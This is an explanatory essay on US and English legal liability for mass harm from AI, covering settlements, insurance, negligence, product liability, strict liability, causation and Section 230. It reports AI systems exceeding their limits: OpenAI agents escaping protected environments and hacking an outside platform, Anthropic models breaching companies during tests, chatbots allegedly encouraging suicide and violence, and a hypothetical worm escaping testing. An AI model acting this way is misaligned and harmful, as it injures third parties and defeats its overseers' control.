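# Who pays when AI systems cause mass harm: legal liability, settlements, insurance and the funds of frontier developers

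## The parties, the kinds of harm and the law that applies

Liability for AI harm is the legal responsibility to pay when an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures people, damages property or causes financial loss. The sums are largest in cases of mass harm, meaning injury or loss to very many people from one event or from many similar ones. Who pays depends both on whom a court can order to pay, and for which losses, and on whether that party, its insurers or its investors can find the money.

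### Who is involved

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a handful of companies dominate the field, several of them in close partnership with cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. A deployer is a business that builds a product or service on a developer's model and offers it to others. The user is whoever gives that product instructions. One company can be both developer and deployer. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT, so a suit over the chatbot usually involves no separate deployer.

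Some of these products are agents, which *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) defines as systems that can interact with their environment independently, often with little or no human oversight. An agent cannot itself owe anyone money. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has issued a non-binding statement on English law, summarised in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Because AI is not a legal person, the taskforce determines liability by looking at the decisions of the people and businesses around it.

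Victims may be users, such as someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice, or strangers who never used the product, such as the owner of a computer that an AI agent breaks into. Unlike strangers, users have normally accepted terms of service.

Insurers and investors may also cover the companies' liabilities. An insurer charges a premium and promises to pay certain losses up to a limit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far, though this expectation does not extend to catastrophic losses. A young company may have little money apart from what investors put in, so their money may go towards claims. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investor funds to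 settle AI lawsuits.

The state has several roles. Legislators write the rules, attorneys general sue companies that break them, and public hospitals and benefit programmes may cover costs that nobody else pays.

### Three patterns of mass harm

One pattern is the single catastrophe, in which the victims share a cause but their losses may range from a death to a day's lost business. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a hypothetical in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm as a test. The worm escapes the test environment, spreads to millions of machines and causes significant property damage. A smaller real event had some of the same features. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their protected environments and hacked into an outside platform, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint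 for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

Harm can also build up one person at a time. By October 2026 private plaintiffs had brought dozens of suits against OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A number of lawsuits allege that ChatGPT drove people to self-harm or suicide. One plaintiff is a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes four new suits that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed in San Francisco on 14 October, after a dozen earlier ones. A single California proceeding coordinates many of these cases, but each family still has to prove what happened to its own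 relative. Even a single claim can be large. In 2025 a Florida jury awarded more than $240 million over one fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot driving software, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026).

In mass infringement, a company violates the same legal right of many people without physically hurting any of them. Copyright is the leading example. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors and publishers over pirated books, the most a frontier developer has so far agreed to pay over its AI. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes the settlement as the largest known in a US copyright case.

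The biggest payment concerns books rather than deaths or cyberattacks, partly because Anthropic had wronged all the copyright owners in the same way. In the *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed a class action, a suit in which a few claimants represent everyone in the same position. He thought it would be straightforward to prove that Anthropic had downloaded the whole collection from pirate libraries. The works were also traceable because Anthropic held catalogues of the files, which included the ISBNs that identify published books. Anthropic had its own reasons for using these catalogues, such as to avoid training on duplicates.

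The law on damages mattered at least as much. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2024), copyright owners can choose an award of $750 to $30,000 for each work instead of proving what they lost, and a court may raise it to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). For that many works, the total could range from about $360 million to about $72 billion. Earlier, when the possible count still ran into the millions, Anthropic complained in a brief of a class threatening "hundreds of billions of dollars in statutory damages", according to Law360. JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training* (2025) reports that Alsup had already rejected the argument that such enormous sums should rule out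 a class action.

Little of this applies to a death or a cyberattack, where victims ordinarily have to prove both their losses and the cause. The settlement was also for how Anthropic acquired its copies of books, not for anything a model did. Alsup had found that training on copyrighted books was not illegal. The $1.5 billion is therefore a poor guide to what a developer would pay after a catastrophe.

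### Kinds of claim

A tort is a civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation. *Introduction to Tort Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) gives the example of a patient who sues after a surgeon amputates the wrong leg. Many tort claims allege negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Others rest on strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. This duty does not depend on an agreement, so the owner of a wrecked computer can bring a claim against a developer he has never dealt with, though he may not win.

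A contract claim is based on a broken promise. If a hospital buys a scheduling agent that does not do what the seller promised, the hospital can sue the seller, who may have a similar claim against the developer. A contract can also cap the damages one side can recover, or include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. These terms generally bind only those who agreed to them, so an injured stranger can still sue even if an indemnity settles which of two companies ends up paying.

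In government enforcement, a public authority brings the case. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had made unfounded claims about safety. Private plaintiffs filed five suits of their own that week, by Bernard and Hendrix's count, so the company must answer both governments and individuals at once over overlapping facts. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, which sued five developers in November 2026, want an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop) rather than money.

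### Kinds of money award

Compensatory damages are meant to put victims in the position they would have been in if the harm had not happened. In the Congressional Research Service's example, someone who carelessly causes $3,000 of property damage may have to pay the owner $3,000. For a bodily injury, compensation includes financial losses such as medical bills and missed wages. It can also include noneconomic damages for pain and suffering, which are harder to measure in money.

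Statutory damages, like those in the copyright case, are based on amounts set in legislation and can far exceed the provable loss. If a company copies a $15 e-book once, the author has arguably lost one sale, but the ordinary minimum award is $750.

A civil penalty is money that a company pays the government for breaking a law, often at a set rate per violation. It punishes the company but doesn't necessarily compensate the people harmed, who may receive nothing even when a state wins a large penalty.

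US courts can award claimants punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish and deter misconduct. They reserve these for particularly egregious conduct, and the Constitution limits their size (Congressional Research Service, *Constitutional Limits on Punitive Damages Awards*, 2010). Punitive damages make the total a company owes hard to predict, because it depends on how badly the company behaved as well as how much harm it did.

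### State law and federal law

Copyright law is federal and applies uniformly across the United States, but tort law is "largely a matter of state rather than federal law", according to the Congressional Research Service. Judges developed much of tort law case by case and legislatures have since amended it, so the same facts can lead to different outcomes under the 50 states' closely related bodies of law. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings varies considerably from state to state, and expect that states could differ similarly on the liability of developers whose models criminals misuse.

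One event that causes mass harm can therefore produce claims under many states' laws. Something similar is already happening to OpenAI. Florida sued it in June 2026, eight more states followed in October, and nine state courts are now set to consider many of the same claims in parallel. Congress could replace state tort law with a federal rule or cap damages, if the Constitution gives it the power to do so.

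Developers face little regulation in advance, and until that changes, Ramakrishnan argues, state tort law will largely govern frontier AI. There is little precedent, because courts began hearing the first major batch of tort suits about these models only in the last few years. English courts have also decided few AI cases, but lawyers at Pinsent Masons read the taskforce's statement as a rejection of the idea that AI operates in a legal vacuum, and they expect the existing rules on contract, negligence and product liability to generally be adequate.

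### The running example: a $20 billion cyberattack

In a hypothetical case, a small start-up builds an agent on a frontier developer's model and offers it to customers. A criminal uses the agent to disable hospital and payment systems. Patients die or are injured, the attack ruins equipment, and businesses lose sales while the systems are down. The losses total $20 billion.

| Loss | Amount |
|---|---|
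| Death and injury: financial losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings | $1 billion |
| Death and injury: pain and grief | $1 billion |
| Physical damage to equipment | $3 billion |
| Lost business with no physical damage | $15 billion |
| Total | $20 billion |

The start-up is the deployer and the criminal is the user. The victims are patients, bereaved families, the owners of the equipment and many businesses. Three-quarters of the total is pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. A shop that cannot take card payments for a week suffers this kind of loss, even though nothing in the shop is damaged.

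The developer in the example has $100 billion of liquid assets, meaning cash and investments that it can quickly turn into cash, and $0.3 billion of insurance. The insurance figure is modelled on OpenAI, which had as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to one of the conflicting figures that Semafor relays. That cover equals 1.5 percent of the $20 billion in losses, while the developer's liquid assets are five times the losses. The criminal is the obvious culprit but is very unlikely to have $20 billion, and a small start-up will not have it either, so the victims' lawyers would seriously consider suing the developer.

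van der Merwe and colleagues use a similar hypothetical, in which a bad actor creates a destructive computer worm with a model that its developer released without reasonable safeguards. The invented case places a start-up between the developer and the criminal, and most of its losses involve no damage to property. Both changes make it harder to say who owes what.

### The order in which a claim moves

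Claimants must first show that the law makes a particular party responsible for a particular loss, which they may be unable to do for some real losses. If several parties are liable, court rulings and contracts then determine how much each one pays.

A settlement or a judgment comes next. The parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, and a claim that does reach judgment can take several years or decades. In practice the stages overlap, because two companies may still be arguing over their shares of the liability when they start to negotiate with the victims.

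The company then pays from its insurance, its own cash or new money from investors. A court can award victims more than the company has, but they cannot collect more than that. The unpaid amount is the shortfall, and victims bear it unless their own insurers or the state cover it.

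## When a developer is liable: negligence, defective products and strict liability

Victims of the cyberattack who sued the developer would probably claim that it was negligent and that its model was a defective product, as families suing OpenAI have done. They could also make the more ambitious claim that training and selling such models is abnormally dangerous, so the developer owes compensation however careful it was.

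### Negligence

A claimant in negligence has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. Causation is especially hard to prove when a criminal directly caused the harm.

A company that releases a chatbot can owe a duty to the people it foreseeably puts at risk. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become obsessed with a Character.AI chatbot. The defendants included the start-up behind the app and Google, where the technology originated. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the negligence claim proceed, reasoning that the defendants had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app to the public (quoted by the law professor Eric Goldman in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

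A developer's duty of care is less certain when a user hurts somebody else. After a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. What a company knew about a particular user may therefore matter a great deal. A stalking victim in San Francisco has sued OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI said it suspended his account when it first learned of the situation, while her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. In an interim order that did not settle who was right, the judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker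 to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

A defendant breaches its duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would in the same position. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Let B be the cost of a precaution, L the size of the loss, and P the probability of that loss that the precaution removes. Leaving the precaution out is negligent when

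B < P × L

Suppose a $50 million safeguard, such as closer monitoring of agents for signs of hacking, would have cut the chance of the $20 billion cyberattack from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. It would have reduced the expected harm by 0.005 × $20 billion, or $100 million, which is twice its cost, so a reasonable developer would have paid for it. If it had cut the chance by a quarter of a percentage point, it would only have broken even.

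The answer also depends on which losses count. Of the $20 billion, $15 billion is lost business with no physical damage, which victims often cannot recover in a negligence claim. If a court excluded that amount, L would be $5 billion and the safeguard would reduce expected losses by only $25 million, so the developer could reasonably have gone without it.

Jurors rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented attack to within half a percentage point. The formula is still a fair guide to what the lawyers will look for: a cheap precaution that the developer skipped and proof that it knew of the danger.

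Finally, the claimant must have suffered damage. If the agent had failed to get into any hospital or payment system, the developer might have been just as careless, but the hospitals would have had no loss to claim for.

### Evidence of what reasonable care requires

A developer's own safety policy may show which precaution it should have taken. If a company promised to test every agent for hacking ability before release and then skipped the test, jurors can infer that the test was feasible and that the company thought it worthwhile. The policy is not conclusive, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires. The state attorneys general suing OpenAI over its safety claims rely on similar evidence. Bernard and Hendrix list an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, guardrails that are easy to get around, and warnings from whistleblowers.

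Courts also consider industry practice when judging whether a defendant took reasonable care, but following it is not always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few owners carried them then. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, industry practice may mean whatever two or three rivals do. Taking more care than average can still help a defendant. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case over a false ChatGPT answer, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025, partly because the claimant, a radio host, had not shown a lack of reasonable care. The judge cited OpenAI's work on reducing errors and its warnings to users.

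Past incidents make later ones easier to foresee. The technology site Techdirt recounts that in July 2026, besides the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three companies during security tests. A developer whose agent breaks into a hospital after that can hardly argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. It cannot blame the agent either. Techdirt also describes an August 2026 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that under the federal hacking statute a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing". It is harder to determine which person did it.

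Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute may establish breach on its own if the claimant belongs to the group the legislature meant to protect and suffers the kind of harm it meant to prevent. Four of the eight cases covered by a motion to bring California's ChatGPT suits together use this theory, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In Garcia, the mother relied on a Florida law against simulated sex online with a minor. Judge Conway let that claim continue because both sides had offered only conclusory arguments about whether the statute covered the chats.

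Few statutes require frontier developers to install specific safeguards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This gives claimants something to cite, but it is unsettled whether a violation would amount to negligence per se. Complying with a regulation helps a defendant but usually does not rule out negligence.

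### Defective products

A company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if it took all reasonable care. But the claimant must prove the defect, which may be in the design or the warnings.

Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. The test suits *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April, aged 16. Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI* summarises his parents' complaint, which alleges that the chatbot encouraged him and instructed him in self-harm. Most people have a view about how safe a homework helper should be for a teenager, but no settled expectations about how well an agent should resist a skilled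 criminal, so the test is less useful to the victims of the cyberattack.

Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh a design's dangers against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer alternative. The test is close to the Hand formula, and the same $50 million safeguard could serve as the alternative design. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant who shows that the design caused the injury can shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer, which must then show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps claimants when only the developer knows how its safeguards work.

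Identifying a better design for a model may be difficult. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that nobody knows precisely why a generative model makes the choices it does. An engineer can redesign a faulty brake, but there may be no particular line of code behind a harmful answer. Claimants get round this by criticising the app around the model, for example because it had no age check or did not alert anyone when a user talked about suicide.

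A failure-to-warn claim is simpler. The mother in Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers, and Conway found this sufficient at that stage. Warnings would have helped little in the cyberattack, because the criminal would have ignored them and the hospitals would never have seen them.

### Whether a model is a product

Product liability applies to an AI model only if the model counts as a product. Courts have traditionally applied it to tangible goods and have been reluctant to extend it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in the book were not a product. The court suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be one, and an AI model resembles both the book and the software.

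Conway divided the app in a similar way, treating Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". Goldman thinks this distinction is illusory because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it tells people. His objection has some force for a chatbot that encourages suicide, where the words do much of the harm. It has less force for an agent that disables a payment system, because the victims would be complaining about what the software did rather than what it said.

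Her ruling on Google matters more for the cyberattack. The mother argued that Google was liable as the maker of a component, meaning a part of someone else's product, and Conway allowed the argument. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that Conway relied on allegations that Google had supplied technology and essential infrastructure and had also "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app. The ruling therefore does not go quite as far as Goldman's worry that any company supplying a model to another firm could be strictly liable for whatever that firm's product does. A developer that had only sold the start-up standard access to its model would have a much better defence than one whose engineers had helped to build the agent.

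OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. In the California cases it calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", and in the Florida State litigation it has asked the court to dismiss three suits partly on this ground, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says the question is open and that courts have typically seen software as a service.

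Courts have differed on whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 one California state judge dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta, reasoning that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state examined the disputed features one by one. A third judge, in Los Angeles, ruled that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue, so losing on product status need not end a case. One of the Los Angeles suits went to trial and produced one of the two jury verdicts against social media companies in March 2026 that Tech Justice Law's *March 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup & Analysis* (2026) describes.

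### The rulings since Garcia

Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. A defendant can still win later, at trial or on summary judgment, when a judge finds that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Conway refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026. No appeals court reviewed her reasoning, and judges elsewhere are free to disagree with it.

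The ruling closest to hers in substance concerns defamation. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google, alleging that its Bard chatbot had falsely accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss in July 2026. She applied ordinary defamation precedents and put off the novel questions, including Starbuck's theory that Google deliberately biased the model against him. His source for that theory was the chatbot itself. Adams thought it too early to rule out that an AI tool could examine its own programming, which means only that Starbuck can look for evidence.

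Other rulings have decided where and how cases will proceed:

- In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), has "product" in its title but does not decide whether ChatGPT is one. Raine was among the five death cases described in the motion for coordination.
- On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to halt *Lyons v. OpenAI*. The suit alleges that ChatGPT drove Stein-Erik Soelberg to kill his mother and himself. OpenAI wanted the court to defer to a state case brought by the mother's estate, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the state case centres on her death and the federal one on his. Seeborg did not rule on whether either claim was sound.
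- In July 2026 a New York federal judge declined to delay the transfer to Texas of a suit over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). Later that month a California judge let other women suing xAI keep their names secret, as Kim reports in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (2026).

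Hagens Berman, the claimant's law firm, quotes Seeborg as saying that federal courts often handle negligence and product liability questions about new technology. State and federal judges may therefore reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

### Section 230 and free speech

Even a well-founded claim fails if federal law bars it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided. Google defeated a suit over fraudulent third-party cryptocurrency apps in its Play Store on this basis, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The claimants may amend their complaint.

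The statute does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the material. A chatbot composes its own answers, so on a plain reading its developer is not protected. The developer could respond that a model only recombines what others have written, or that the user's prompt determines the result. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes a case where that response is at least arguable. Three Tennessee teenagers allege that xAI's model Grok, at a user's request, turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material.

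The Regional Court of Munich treated AI-generated text as Google's own when it issued a temporary injunction against the company, whose AI search overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Techdirt reports that the court distinguished the overviews from ordinary search results because the overviews contained original statements. The ruling does not bind American courts, but they will face the same question of whether AI text is the company's own.

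Social media claimants have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over a platform's design instead of its content. In a tentative ruling in February 2026, a California judge rejected TikTok's Section 230 defense against the state's claims about addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta has asked for the Los Angeles verdict to be thrown out, arguing that the young woman was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform. Chatbot makers would find that argument harder to use. It would also apply poorly to the cyberattack, because the hospitals would be suing over what the agent did to their computers, not over anything it published.

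The First Amendment defence is more serious, at least for chatbots. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". Goldman calls this plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis cursory and says that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Their criticism is persuasive, but the suit would not automatically fail if the output were speech, because some speech, such as defamation and incitement, can still lead to liability.

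Courts have also disagreed about whether free speech protects software that selects or presents content. Goldman cites an Illinois ruling that rejected, on free-speech grounds, claims over the allegedly addictive game platform Roblox. But a California federal judge has held that algorithms which predict what will interest a viewer are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*.

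The Florida State cases could produce a more direct ruling. In those cases, OpenAI argues that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. One victim's widow has responded that the First Amendment cannot shield the company's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. OpenAI's position is strongest for facts that the gunman could have found in a library. It would be much weaker for an agent that carries out an attack itself, because the attack would not be protected speech.

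### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

A company that carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable for the physical harm that results, even if it took every reasonable precaution and sold no defective product. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. Judges decide which activities qualify, and many use six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute:

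- the degree of risk to people or property
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- whether the activity is in common usage
- whether it is unsuitable for the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Under the third *Restatement*'s shorter test, an activity qualifies if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

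In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should apply strict liability to the training and deployment of advanced AI systems. His main reason is that developers do not know how to make a highly capable model reliably do what they intend, so even a careful company could release one that causes a catastrophe. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne also asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties.

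In the earlier example, a developer that buys the $50 million safeguard still leaves a 1.5 percent chance of a $20 billion loss, an expected loss of $300 million. If no other precaution was worth its cost, the developer was not negligent and would owe nothing after an attack. Strict liability would make it pay anyway. This would give it a reason to look for precautions that a claimant's lawyer would not think of, or to delay a release whose profits did not justify the danger. However, the rule covers only physical harm. Only $5 billion of the $20 billion involves injury or damaged equipment, so strict liability would shift at most $75 million of the expected loss to the developer.

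One objection is that AI is now in common usage. Weil's supporters can answer that only a few companies train frontier models, even though many people use them. But the third *Restatement*'s commentary treats electricity and gas supply as common even where a single company runs the network. By that reasoning, a widely used model probably does not qualify. A model still in training or testing is different because nobody outside the company uses it yet. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents happened during testing.

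Opponents also argue that AI is too valuable to burden with strict liability. The rule would not ban anything, and a company whose product does far more good than harm should be able to pay for the harm. But a developer earns only part of the value its models create. If a researcher uses a model to find a new drug, most of the benefit goes to patients. A developer that pays for all the physical harm its models cause, but earns only a fraction of the benefit, might hold back models that would benefit society overall.

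Judges are most likely to accept the reply that negligence liability is enough. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to the company that had shipped it, because proper care would prevent such leaks. A court could reject strict liability for the cyberattack for the same reason if ordinary monitoring would have caught the criminal. Weil's argument better fits a model that evades every reasonable control without anyone's help. Even then, a judge would need convincing evidence that the developer could not have prevented the harm. To avoid strict liability, the developer would have to argue that it could have prevented the harm, which is the opposite of what it would normally argue in a negligence case.

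## Proving causation, misuse by third parties and losses that cannot be recovered

Besides negligence or a defect, the victims of the cyberattack must prove that their harm would not have happened without the developer's wrongdoing (factual causation) and that the link between the two is close enough to justify liability (proximate causation). Even then, they can recover only the kinds of loss that tort law recognises, which probably excludes most of the $20 billion.

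### Whether the model made a difference

Courts usually decide factual causation with the but-for test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing. If a driver with broken headlights hits a pedestrian at noon, the headlights are not a but-for cause, because working ones would not have prevented the accident. After the cyberattack, jurors would have to imagine what the criminal would have done without the agent. He might have given up, or he might have used a rival developer's model, downloaded a free one, hired a hacker or written the code himself.

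The but-for test can let a developer escape liability because its rivals were careless too. If five companies sell equally unguarded models, each can argue that a criminal who used its model for a cyberattack would have gone to one of the others. Courts relax the test when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, since otherwise neither fire-starter would have to pay. That exception fits the cyberattack poorly because the rivals' models were not used in it.

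In a negligence case, jurors consider what would have happened if the developer had taken proper care, not if its model had never existed. If the developer was at fault for failing to monitor agents, the victims must show that monitoring would have stopped the particular criminal who harmed them.

### The arithmetic of "more likely than not"

Claimants in a civil case must show that their account is more likely than not to be true, which means a probability above 50 percent. Suppose an attack of a certain kind succeeds 4 percent of the time without a model's help and 6 percent of the time with it. In 1,000 attempts, 40 would succeed without the model and 60 with it, so the model accounts for 20 of the 60 successes. The victims of one successful attack cannot tell whether theirs was among the 20. The chance that the model made the difference is

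(6 − 4) / 6 = 1/3

and the claim fails. If the model raises the chance of success from 2 percent to 6 percent, the result is (6 − 2) / 6, or two thirds, and the claim can succeed. Put generally, the model has to more than double the chance of a successful attack.

Some judges already apply this threshold to drugs and chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), the Ninth Circuit ruled against families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects, partly because their experts could not say that it had more than doubled the risk.

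Under this threshold, a developer that skips a precaution well worth its price may never have to pay if the precaution would not have halved the risk. The $50 million safeguard, for example, would have cut the chance of the $20 billion attack from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. Leaving it out was negligent if all the losses count, but it would have stopped only a quarter of such attacks (0.5 / 2), so on these figures the victims lose.

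The one-third figure assumes that the 4 percent allows for everything the criminal might have used instead, including other models. It also assumes that the model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, as a chatbot might by giving a criminal bad advice. If the model spoiled 11 of the 40 attacks that would have succeeded without it, only 29 of the 60 successes would have happened anyway. The other 31, just over half, would be due to the model. One third is therefore a minimum. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have long made this point about the use of such ratios in court.

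An AI agent can cause harm by making an attack larger as well as by making it more likely. If a criminal could have disabled one hospital by himself but the agent let him disable fifty, the agent caused the damage at the other forty-nine, even though some attack would have happened anyway.

A more basic objection is that an average over 1,000 attacks is a poor guide to one attack when better evidence exists. If logs show that the criminal failed for weeks until the agent found a way in, jurors can find causation whatever the average is. A favourable ratio may also not be enough on its own. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car off course on a street where only the defendant had a licence to run a bus route. Massachusetts' highest court held that the licence was not enough evidence to send the case to a jury. In any case, nobody has data on 1,000 comparable cyberattacks,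 so each side's experts would have to estimate the percentages.

The all-or-nothing outcome is the hardest part to defend. If a model raises an attack's chance of success from 4 to 6 percent, it causes 20 of every 60 successful attacks, but its developer pays for none. If it raises the chance from 2 to 6 percent, it causes 40 of the 60, and the developer pays for all of them. Courts could instead award damages in proportion to the probability that the model caused the harm. Massachusetts's highest court did this in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008) for a patient whose doctor had reduced his chance of survival, but it limited the ruling to medical negligence.

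### When a criminal's act breaks the chain

Proximate causation protects defendants from liability for remote or freakish consequences. The usual test is whether the harm was one of the foreseeable risks that made the conduct wrongful. A third party's deliberate crime can break the chain of causation, but usually not if the danger of that crime was the reason to take care. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable to a tenant whom an intruder had attacked, because the landlord had let security lapse while assaults in the building were increasing.

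The developer in the running example would struggle to call a cyberattack unforeseeable if it had tested the agent for hacking ability before release. It would do better to blame the start-up. If the start-up had secretly switched off the safeguards, the developer could argue that it had guarded against misuse by criminals but not against interference by its own customer.

Foreseeability may not be enough to make a company liable for failing to stop someone else from causing harm. American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from a third party, unless they helped to create the danger or have a special relationship with the victim or the third party. The best-known example of such a relationship comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The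 California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her or the police.

In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station because the station had helped create the danger. It had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing after him forced another driver off the road. The station was liable even though the teenagers had chosen to speed.

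### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. The lawsuits that followed are the most important current test of whether a developer is liable for a user's violence.

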